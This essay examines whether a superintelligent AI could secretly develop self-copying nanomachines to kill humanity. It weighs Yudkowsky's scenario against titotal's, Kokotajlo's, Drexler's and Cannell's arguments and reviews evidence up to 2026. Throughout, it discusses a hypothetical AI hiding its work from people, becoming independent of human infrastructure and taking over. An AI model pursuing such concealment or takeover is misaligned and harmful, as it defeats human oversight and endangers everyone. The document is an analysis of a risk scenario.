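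Drexler also discussed lower bounds, but his were on the performance of finished machines. His calculations are of little help in estimating how quickly anyone could get from today's laboratories to those machines, and the scenario depends on that speed too. Someone could accept everything in *Nanosystems* and still expect the development to take fifty years.

Yudkowsky took several ideas from *Nanosystems*: stiff parts, positional chemistry, fast self-copying and the plan of starting from proteins. He added the AI designer, the speed and the secrecy, and replaced Drexler's benchtop factory with machines that use sunlight and the elements in the air.

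In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and moved the nanotechnology to an online supplement. One page of it, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, treats the two kinds of machine as one. It claims that systems like Drexler's could copy themselves from sunlight and air, and elsewhere that they could double every hour, but the one-hour figure comes from calculations for a factory with a feed line. For the free-living kind, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a paper by Robert Freitas, who calculated that solar-powered machines about a micrometre across could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in under three days. In a footnote they call this a middling estimate, because some of its assumptions are too cautious and others not cautious enough. The physical limit might be three hours or thirty days.

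They also point to algae, which are about a micrometre wide, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Algae are proof that free-living replicators can exist. But their working parts are soft proteins in water, so they are weak evidence that anyone could build a stiff, dry version.

### titotal's investigation

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023), who works on nanoscale simulations, checked the scenario against the research record in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. He first searched for the term "diamondoid bacteria". Google Scholar had no matches, and the few on the wider web all led back to Yudkowsky. He thought using the term would backfire, because readers who looked up something so scientific-sounding and found nothing would conclude that Yudkowsky was making things up. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had mostly switched to "covalently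 bonded", which titotal thought was worse, because all existing bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all its listed publications were theoretical, and its only experimental partner was Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that the group's work on diamond had yielded only a few poorly resolved images. An operator working on silicon can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the tip has to be moved to a metal sample for repair and then back.

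titotal also went through one of the collaboration's simulation papers on placing carbon dimers. It found that two loaded tools that met would fuse, and that a tool could tear hydrogen off its neighbour and spoil itself. Either would be a serious problem for a factory with huge numbers of tools working side by side, unless its designers kept them apart.

He guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the 2023 rate of research, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky reported that Drexler's rough estimate had been 2015, and himself guessed 2010 at the latest. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a retrospective blog post, attributes Drexler's error to underestimating the basic science. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040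 at 1 to 2 per cent, even without AI that transforms the economy.

titotal then asked how much AI would help over the next decade or so, assuming no sudden explosion in its intelligence. He did not think theory could replace experiment. Exact quantum calculations are out of reach, as Drexler had recognised, and the approximations also become costly as the number of atoms grows. A good calculation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Machine learning would speed up some of these calculations, but in 2023 he mostly used AI for coding and paperwork.

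Laboratory work looked even harder to speed up. An AI can learn Go by playing a hundred thousand games a minute, but in a laboratory people have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. They also have to find out why experiments fail, and titotal doubted that any AI of the time could work out that a careless colleague had been contaminating the samples. He concluded that this would be a poor method for an AI planning to destroy humanity, and that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping the attack if they looked for it.

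### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied in the comments that titotal had missed the main point. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce such machines in our lifetimes. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. The two men exchanged rough probabilities:

| | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
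| A self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle | about 80% | 0–10% |
| A powerful self-copying machine of some material is possible | about 95% | above 95% |
| Something like a super-powerful nanofactory will appear | about 50% | no figure |
| It will consist of diamondoid | about 5% | no figure |

Their estimates in the second row look closer than they were, because they had different machines in mind. Kokotajlo meant a machine dramatically more capable and programmable than ordinary life. titotal meant something more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and he had no idea how much more impressive it could get. Still, neither expected the machines to be diamondoid. Kokotajlo thought diamondoid was probably possible, but he expected builders to reach a good-enough material long before the best one.

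To separate whether the machines are possible from how quickly they could be built, Kokotajlo imagined a galaxy of superintelligences working on them for a million years. He and titotal both thought this effort would almost certainly succeed if the machines were possible. Kokotajlo argued that nobody knows, even to within many powers of ten, how much insight, computing and experiment the job needs, so some probability should go to amounts that a million superintelligences could supply. titotal answered that a galaxy would have plenty of laboratories and nobody to hide from, so success there would be weak evidence about what could be done in a few years on Earth.

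In the realistic case, titotal argued, the AI would either use human laboratories and work at a human pace, or wait for people to build automated ones, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought people could do the AI's physical work without limiting how fast it thinks. He thought an AI with an obedient country working for it might have an automated laboratory in less than a year, or in a couple of years. titotal wondered why an AI that could control a country so completely would need nanotechnology.

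Kokotajlo then clarified that he was not assuming secrecy, or that the machines would come before the takeover. That makes his position easier to defend, but it gives up the fourth premise, and with it the scenario in which everyone dies without warning. In titotal's view, it also made the machines irrelevant to whether AI could defeat humanity. Kokotajlo admitted that his 50 per cent was a guess, and titotal's doubts rested on his own judgement of how hard the work is.

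In another thought experiment from these online debates, a team of humans has a billion years to think, but only 10³⁰ computer operations and practically no useful experiments. Its proposer put their chance of success at about 40 per cent.

titotal invited someone to model an earthly scenario, but neither man had the energy to do it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends this sort of exercise for future technologies in general. The forecaster defines the technology concretely, specifies how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control, and then estimates how long they would need. Kokotajlo and titotal had specified very little of this, which is one reason they could not settle much.

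### Thinking instead of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the design of such machines "mostly" a cognitive challenge and do not expect the testing to take very long. They defend this in another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, where they first concede that speeding up one part of a task does not shorten the rest. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding a horse to and from the store, a car ten times faster makes the whole trip only 2.5 times faster. It still takes 1.2 hours, because the hour in the store remains.

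By the same arithmetic, if unavoidable experiments made up only 5 per cent of titotal's 60 years, they would still take three years, however fast the AI thought. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the laboratory time is unavoidable.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better thinker could avoid most of the wait for experiments. It might find the answer in old data, or replace a slow test with many quick, unreliable ones run in parallel. It could combine several experiments and untangle the results afterwards, or build equipment that runs them faster. It could also design a device that works whichever of its guesses is right. Their example is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and astronomers first tested on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. Careful physicists did not need to wait for the eclipse, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's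 orbit.

Einstein's case shows that a good theorist can learn a lot from old observations. Mechanosynthesis gives a theorist less to work with, because the theory is already known and the hard part is applying it to particular clusters of atoms. For example, the calculations for CBN's germanium tool slightly favoured the carbon staying on the tool, but on capped silicon it rarely did. An AI with better approximations might have predicted that result. But a factory would involve many such reactions, and some will be too finely balanced to predict.

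Their other example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because its scientists kept removing bottlenecks. Most of the mapping happened in the final two years. This is a good precedent for a project speeding up sharply near its end, although the researchers needed about eleven years to reach that point.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as an example of a task that an AI could not learn by failing a million times, because that would be too expensive. The AI would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere and succeed within a few tries. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI could do that. This is his main disagreement with titotal, who expects unforeseen problems at every stage.

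Drexler agrees with Yudkowsky that design limits progress, but he expects a longer path. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), he wrote that AI had removed the obstacle of protein design after forty disappointing years. He expects design to be the bottleneck again in later stages, with AI determining how fast they go, but he also wrote that the chain of developments "remains long", running through several more generations of materials and devices. In 2008 Yudkowsky had guessed that it would take a week to get from solving protein folding to such machines. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that largely solved the prediction of protein structures, appeared in 2020. The years since then do not refute him, because AlphaFold 2 is a specialised program and he was imagining a fast general mind, but they do show that folding was only one of many obstacles.

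### The 2023 claims in 2026

titotal's description of the field has aged worse than his argument. He called diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and thought that placing even one carbon dimer on a surface had proved too hard. CBN has since placed hundreds. It did so on silicon, not diamond, and titotal had suggested that the earlier theorists might have produced something useful to experimenters if they had studied silicon as well. CBN's tools also avoid the problem of fouling one another, since each sits on a wafer under a protective iodine atom until the operators need it. That works for a microscope using one tool at a time, but a factory would have to keep vast numbers of uncapped tools apart.

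Moriarty had told titotal that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) have since reviewed two decades of work by Moriarty's group in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*. They describe building metal clusters atom by atom from the tip, and close by asking how far AI could improve control of the probe over the next decade or so.

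AI has already taken over some of this work. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites a paper by Zhu and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* that year, on a deep-learning system that carries out reactions at chosen single bonds in molecules on gold. In July 2026 a team at Boston College gave general-purpose language models control of a scanning tunnelling microscope, as Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*. The models had to repair the microscope's tip, which can take an expert hours of trial and error. The usual treatments are unpredictable. In one run, the first of two identical voltage pulses made the tip worse and the second sharpened it.

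After some training from a human operator, an agent restored a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes with no further help. Another agent, running a different model, did the same in 116 minutes, even though the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed, a problem the operator had told it about in advance. When the motor had first jammed, without warning, the agent noticed something was wrong but guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto glue. Later it told the motor to take 6,000 steps, and the tip moved about 6.5 nanometres.

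The team also bent a tip on purpose without telling the agent. The agent tried every treatment it had, suspected that the tip had a second point, and stopped without working out that the tip was bent. The 2026 agent therefore failed a test much like titotal's case of the careless colleague, but the human operator who took over could not fix the tip either. In another run, the agent could not find a clean patch of sample and recommended replacing the tip. A person instead turned the sample holder by hand, which the software could not do, and the agent finished 29 minutes later.

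These agents only prepared tips and did not build anything. Most of their obstacles were missing information or physical tasks they could not do, and better sensors and motors would remove some of these without smarter AI. AI models now do research-level calculations in physics, far beyond the help with coding that titotal described, which weakens his guess that AI would add only modestly to the theory. Simulating large numbers of atoms still takes a lot of computation, although a better theorist can choose which simulations are worth running.

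Researchers have made much less progress on the later bottlenecks, and nobody has shown how to get from one microscope placing one dimer at a time to a factory. Yudkowsky's route would avoid the microscope by using proteins to build the first machines. titotal asked why a wobbly biological machine would hold a reactive tool better than a precisely controlled instrument does, and nobody has answered him with an experiment.

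The chance of detection depends on who does the work. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* predicts a long development with clear warning signs. A human programme would publish papers, file patents and hire people, as CBN has done. An AI working in secret would try to avoid doing these things, but the more experiments it had to run, the more people and equipment it would need. The second and fourth premises therefore depend on each other, because the plan stays hidden only if reasoning can replace most of the laboratory work.

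### Takeover without nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares say their case does not depend on nanotechnology. In their book's takeover story, they deliberately give the AI no general ability to build with atomic precision, and they argue in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that people would lose to a superintelligence even without that ability. They still think a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology. Other accounts of losing control of AI leave the subject out. For example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano did not mention nanotechnology or biotechnology in his essay *What failure looks like*.

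In his 2024 essay, Drexler wrote that AI is pivotal and physical technologies, including nanotechnology, are secondary, because ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects. Weaker AIs may be running much of the economy before any AI can design a nanofactory, in which case the decisive events would come earlier.

Nanotechnology matters in Yudkowsky's argument because it would make the AI independent of human infrastructure almost at once. Without it or something equally fast, an AI would need power stations, chip factories and the people who run them until it had enough robots to replace them. It might still win, but killing everyone early would cut off its supplies, and people would have longer to notice what was happening.

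## Would molecular machines outperform living cells? Rod logic, materials and Cannell's argument

An AI operating without people would also lack their chip factories, so its new machines would need to build computers. *Nanosystems* contains a design for a mechanical computer, and Drexler's figures for it are part of the reason Yudkowsky and others expect designed machines to far outperform evolved ones. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, thinks physics allows little improvement over evolved machines.

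### Rod logic

The computer consists of rods about a nanometre wide that slide in channels inside a solid housing. Each rod carries knobs. Where two rods cross at right angles, a knob on one can block a knob on the other, so the position of the first rod determines whether the second can move. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, describes how this blocking makes a logic gate. Suppose an output rod crosses two input rods and can slide only if neither blocks it. An input counts as 1 when it is out of the way, and the output counts as 1 when it has not moved. The output is then 0 only when both inputs are 1, which makes this a NAND gate. Engineers can build any logic function from NAND gates alone.

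A clock mechanism pulls on each output rod through a spring. The rod slides if it is free, and the spring stretches if the rod is blocked. When the clock reverses, the rods return to their starting positions and the springs give back most of the energy. The gates lose the rest mainly to drag.

Clearing memory also releases heat. In a simplified version of Drexler's register, a ball sits at one end of a slot for 0 and at the other end for 1, with a barrier between them. To clear the register, the mechanism lowers the barrier, lets the ball move freely between the two halves, and then pushes it to the 0 end. The push halves the number of places the ball could be. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that halving the possibilities in this way must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

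Drexler's example processor has a million gates and 10,000 registers in a cube about 400 nanometres on a side. According to Freitas, it performs about a billion operations a second on 60 nanowatts. That works out at 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, which roughly matches the book's headline figure of 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Rintamaki could find no explicit calculation for the headline figure.

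At the headline rate, each instruction uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. The multiple is so large because an instruction involves the whole processor. Drag dissipates 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per gate per cycle, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for a million gates. Clearing all 10,000 registers would dissipate at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so on these figures erasing data can release more heat than drag does.

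Cooling limits how tightly the processors can be packed. A solid cubic centimetre of them would give off about a megawatt, ten times what the book's cooling system could remove. That system pumps a liquid containing tiny packaged ice particles, which absorb heat as they melt. Based on the heat capacity Rintamaki quotes, a computer of one cubic centimetre would need about 0.8 litres of coolant pumped through it each second to remove 100 kilowatts.

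Rod logic would also be slow by electronic standards. A push travels along a diamond rod at roughly the speed of sound in diamond, about 10⁴ metres a second, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light. Freitas thought electronic devices might switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Rintamaki expects electronics to remain faster, partly because of the friction that Drexler missed. He thinks the main attraction of rod logic is its small size. He models a 2024 electronic gate as a cube 24 nanometres wide, which has nearly 900 times the volume of one of Drexler's gates.

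### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasure. If a machine adds two 32-bit numbers and keeps only a 32-bit total, it loses 32 bits and must release at least 32 times kT ln 2 of heat. If it also keeps one of the original numbers, it can recover the other by subtraction, so no information is lost and the limit doesn't require it to release any heat.

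Reversible computers use gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. The Fredkin gate, for example, has three inputs, one of which decides whether the other two swap places. Passing the outputs through a second Fredkin gate restores the original inputs. A reversible computer can therefore finish a calculation, copy the answer, and run backwards to reset its working memory instead of erasing it. This takes extra time and memory. The machine still loses energy to friction, but it loses less per operation when it runs more slowly.

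Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, designed a mechanical computer to exploit this. It has no sliding rods, gears or springs in its logic, only stiff bars joined by pivots. Two arrangements of these parts do all the work:

- A lock is a pair of parallelogram frames joined by a bar. Each frame can stand upright for 0 or lean over for 1. When one leans, the joining bar tilts and is no longer parallel to the sides of the other frame, which jams.
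- A balance is a bar with an input at its middle and an output at each end. If a lock holds one end still, a push on the middle moves the other end.

The team could use locks and balances to make every standard gate, including the Fredkin gate, and a memory that passes data from cell to cell. Running the clock backwards sends the data back the way it came.

Merkle and colleagues estimated that a molecular version of one pivot would lose about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per movement at 100 million cycles a second, and that a complete lock would lose about ten times as much.

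| Operation | Heat released (joules) | Compared with the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching an electronic gate (Rintamaki's figure) | 10⁻¹⁸ | 350 times as much |
| Erasing one bit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | the limit itself |
| One cycle of a rod-logic gate | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | about 1/220 |
| Moving one molecular lock | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ | about 1/120,000 |

The last two rows include only friction losses, and nobody has built the machines they describe. The pivot figure comes from a model in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017), which notes that measuring friction this low directly would take very long simulations. The model treats a rotor on its own. In a working gate, the attached bars and neighbouring rotors could change the drag, and the clock would also have to waste almost no energy.

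The design also lacks the compactness that Rintamaki valued. The lock that Merkle and colleagues modelled has 120,695 atoms and occupies about 6,000 cubic nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of a rod-logic gate. That is almost half the volume of Rintamaki's electronic gate, and a complete mechanical gate needs several locks.

Merkle and colleagues had no working system when they published, only plans for a demonstration with 3D-printed links bolted to pegboard. Engineers have made related devices at large sizes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Material Logic* project printed plastic logic gates that bend instead of pivoting, and their measured performance matched the computer model. CBN Nano Technologies (2017), the company behind the carbon-placement experiments, has patented a mechanical computing design. Merkle and colleagues calculated that commercial micromachining could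 fit the mechanical equivalent of the Intel 4004, a simple processor from 1971, on a chip 2.8 centimetres square. Freitas had calculated that rod logic could fit a similar processor into a cube 33 nanometres wide.

### Cannell's argument

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, because it has to pump thousands of ions in and out of its nerve fibres after each signal. He took this as a sign that a far more efficient mind is possible. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, had argued that brains are close to the practical limits, and in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) he extended the argument to cells and nanotechnology. It runs as follows:

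1. Conventional computers, brains included, throw away the energy of each bit they switch. A switch operating at the Landauer minimum is wrong about half the time, so a reliable one needs up to about one electronvolt, some 50 times more.
2. Sending a bit along a wire costs energy too. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles a nanometre long, each of which must spend one bit's worth of energy to pass the signal on. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to the measured figure for wires in real chips. (A femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.)
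3. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, does something like multiplication with a noisy analogue signal. For eight-bit precision it needs about 100,000 charged particles. The brain's wiring and synapses should therefore need at least 0.1 to 1 watt each. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for its size.
4. Cells are already self-copying robots, and they copy DNA and rearrange matter with close to the least possible energy. Energy efficiency is the main constraint on any such machine.
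5. An AI therefore cannot make its hardware vastly more efficient, and it cannot build replicators that use much less energy than living things.

Cannell does not conclude that AI is safe. He thinks that if it causes human extinction, it will probably be by slowly outcompeting people economically, and he considers engineered disease a more likely weapon than Drexler's machines. His follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), describes its target as the idea that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation in days or hours.

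Cannell supported the claims about brains with pages of estimates, but gave the claim about cells only a short paragraph. Drexler's figures partly support the claim about cells. A factory that gives off 1.1 kilowatts for an hour while making a kilogram of carbon products releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per atom, or 27 times the Landauer limit. If cells are as energy-efficient as Cannell believes, the factory would have little or no advantage in energy. Its claimed advantages are speed and the range of materials it can handle, and Cannell says little about either in his argument.

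### Wires, factories and jet planes

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023), a pseudonymous reply on the forum LessWrong, rejected the first three steps as claims about physics. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but the machine can recover most of that energy afterwards, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. Brains may multiply with analogue signals, but a computer doesn't have to. The minimum energy needed to multiply two eight-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, against roughly 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive coasting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

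Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, which erase information as they run, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He doubted that reversible computers would ever be practical, since hardly anyone was working on them. This is a reasonable view of what engineers can do soon. But in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he had said that a superintelligence would have to rewrite the laws of physics to beat biology's efficiency by much, and for computing, at least, the existing laws allow much greater efficiency. He also argued there that reversible computing would not help replicators, because their job is to rearrange matter irreversibly. DaemonicSigil's reply was about brains and does not refute that point.

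Cannell's wiring estimate fared worse. Cannell partly funded a small prize for technical criticism of his work. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised the contest and announced the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, objected to treating a wire as a row of tiles that each copy a bit from their neighbour. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same moment, so no such copying happens and Landauer's reasoning does not apply.

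A commenter called spxtr tested the estimate against a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long. With a one-watt input signal, the cable loses about nine-tenths of the power as heat. In theory it can still carry 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. This shows that the losses in chip wires come from engineering constraints and not from a law of nature, but the cable is far too thick for a chip, so it does not show that chip wires could do as well. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, concluded that the tile model "seems likely invalid", though he judged the debate as a layman.

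Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether efficiency matters. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he wrote that even if Cannell were right about everything, a superintelligence could make a brain the size of a factory and run it from a power station. Another reader repeated an earlier reply to Cannell, that a bird may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. Cannell accepted that energy would not be a tight constraint on early human-level AI, though he expected it to become a growing share of the cost. A megawatt, 100,000 times his figure for the brain, would run only about a hundred racks in a data centre.

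Replicators in the open are a harder case because they cannot draw power from a power station. The ones Yudkowsky describes would run on sunlight, so how well they competed with algae would depend on how much light they caught and how quickly they used it to make copies. Cannell gives no figures for either. A replicator that was less energy-efficient than algae could still spread faster if nothing ate it.

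### Flesh, bone and diamond

Yudkowsky has a different reason for thinking that biology can be improved on. The atoms along a protein chain share strong covalent bonds, but much weaker forces, which he calls "static cling", hold the folded chain in shape and attach it to other proteins. In his view, evolution could not replace these forces because it works only through small changes that are each immediately beneficial, whereas an engineer can change several things together. When he replaced "diamondoid" with "covalently bonded", he meant machines like bacteria but with strong bonds where cells rely on weak ones.

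In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the pseudonymous writer bhauth replied that Yudkowsky had conflated several kinds of strength. Bone resists crushing better than wood, but many woods are harder to pull apart. Diamond is very stiff, but it splits along flat planes, and a large crystal withstands impact less well than some protein materials. Weak attractions can also add up. In wood, they act over the whole surface of long cellulose fibres and are together strong enough to carry the load, much as glue does in carbon-fibre composites.

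The strength of a large object usually depends on its flaws, because cracks start at them. The diamond films that bhauth cites broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, less than a hundredth of the 50,000 that *Nanosystems* predicts for large components. However, Drexler's parts are supposed to have almost no flaws, so the films are a poor guide to them. A commenter on bhauth's post similarly argued that composites with the right structure at the smallest scale can approach their theoretical strength, as spider silk does, and that the strength of the bonds then sets the limit. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore more plausible as a description of what a working nanofactory would produce than as an explanation of why bone is weaker than diamond today.

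They also disagreed about why no animal has diamond bones. Yudkowsky suspected that enzymes could make diamond but that such enzymes had never evolved, perhaps because three mutations would have to occur together. bhauth thought the obstacle was chemical. Enzymes join carbon atoms by using nearby chemical groups to stabilize the half-finished product. In diamond, three neighbours already hold a carbon atom rigidly in place when the fourth arrives, so the reaction needs a radical or something equally reactive, which an enzyme in water cannot control. A reader who had first thought an enzyme might manage it came to think it would be very hard.

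Drexler's designs and CBN's experiments also rely on radicals, but keep them away from water. A free-living machine would have to carry its own protection against water.

Weak bonds also let proteins change shape as they work, and grip a molecule and then release it. A stiff machine would need another way to do these things. titotal compared strong bonding to laying bricks with superglue on one's gloves. Jones's case for soft machines rests on similar grounds. Yudkowsky had cited the freely rotating wheel as a useful design that evolution rarely finds. bhauth listed rotating proteins that unwind, repair and transport DNA, and argued that cells have few others because mechanisms that move back and forth are usually smaller and easier to evolve.

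Stronger materials would help an AI build better aircraft or soldiers, but replicators may not need them. One reader of bhauth's post pointed out that machines competing with trees for light would not need taller stalks, because they could eat the trees from the ground and then lie flat to collect sunlight. Yudkowsky has said that an AI might take over algae and have them build the computers it needs to survive without people.
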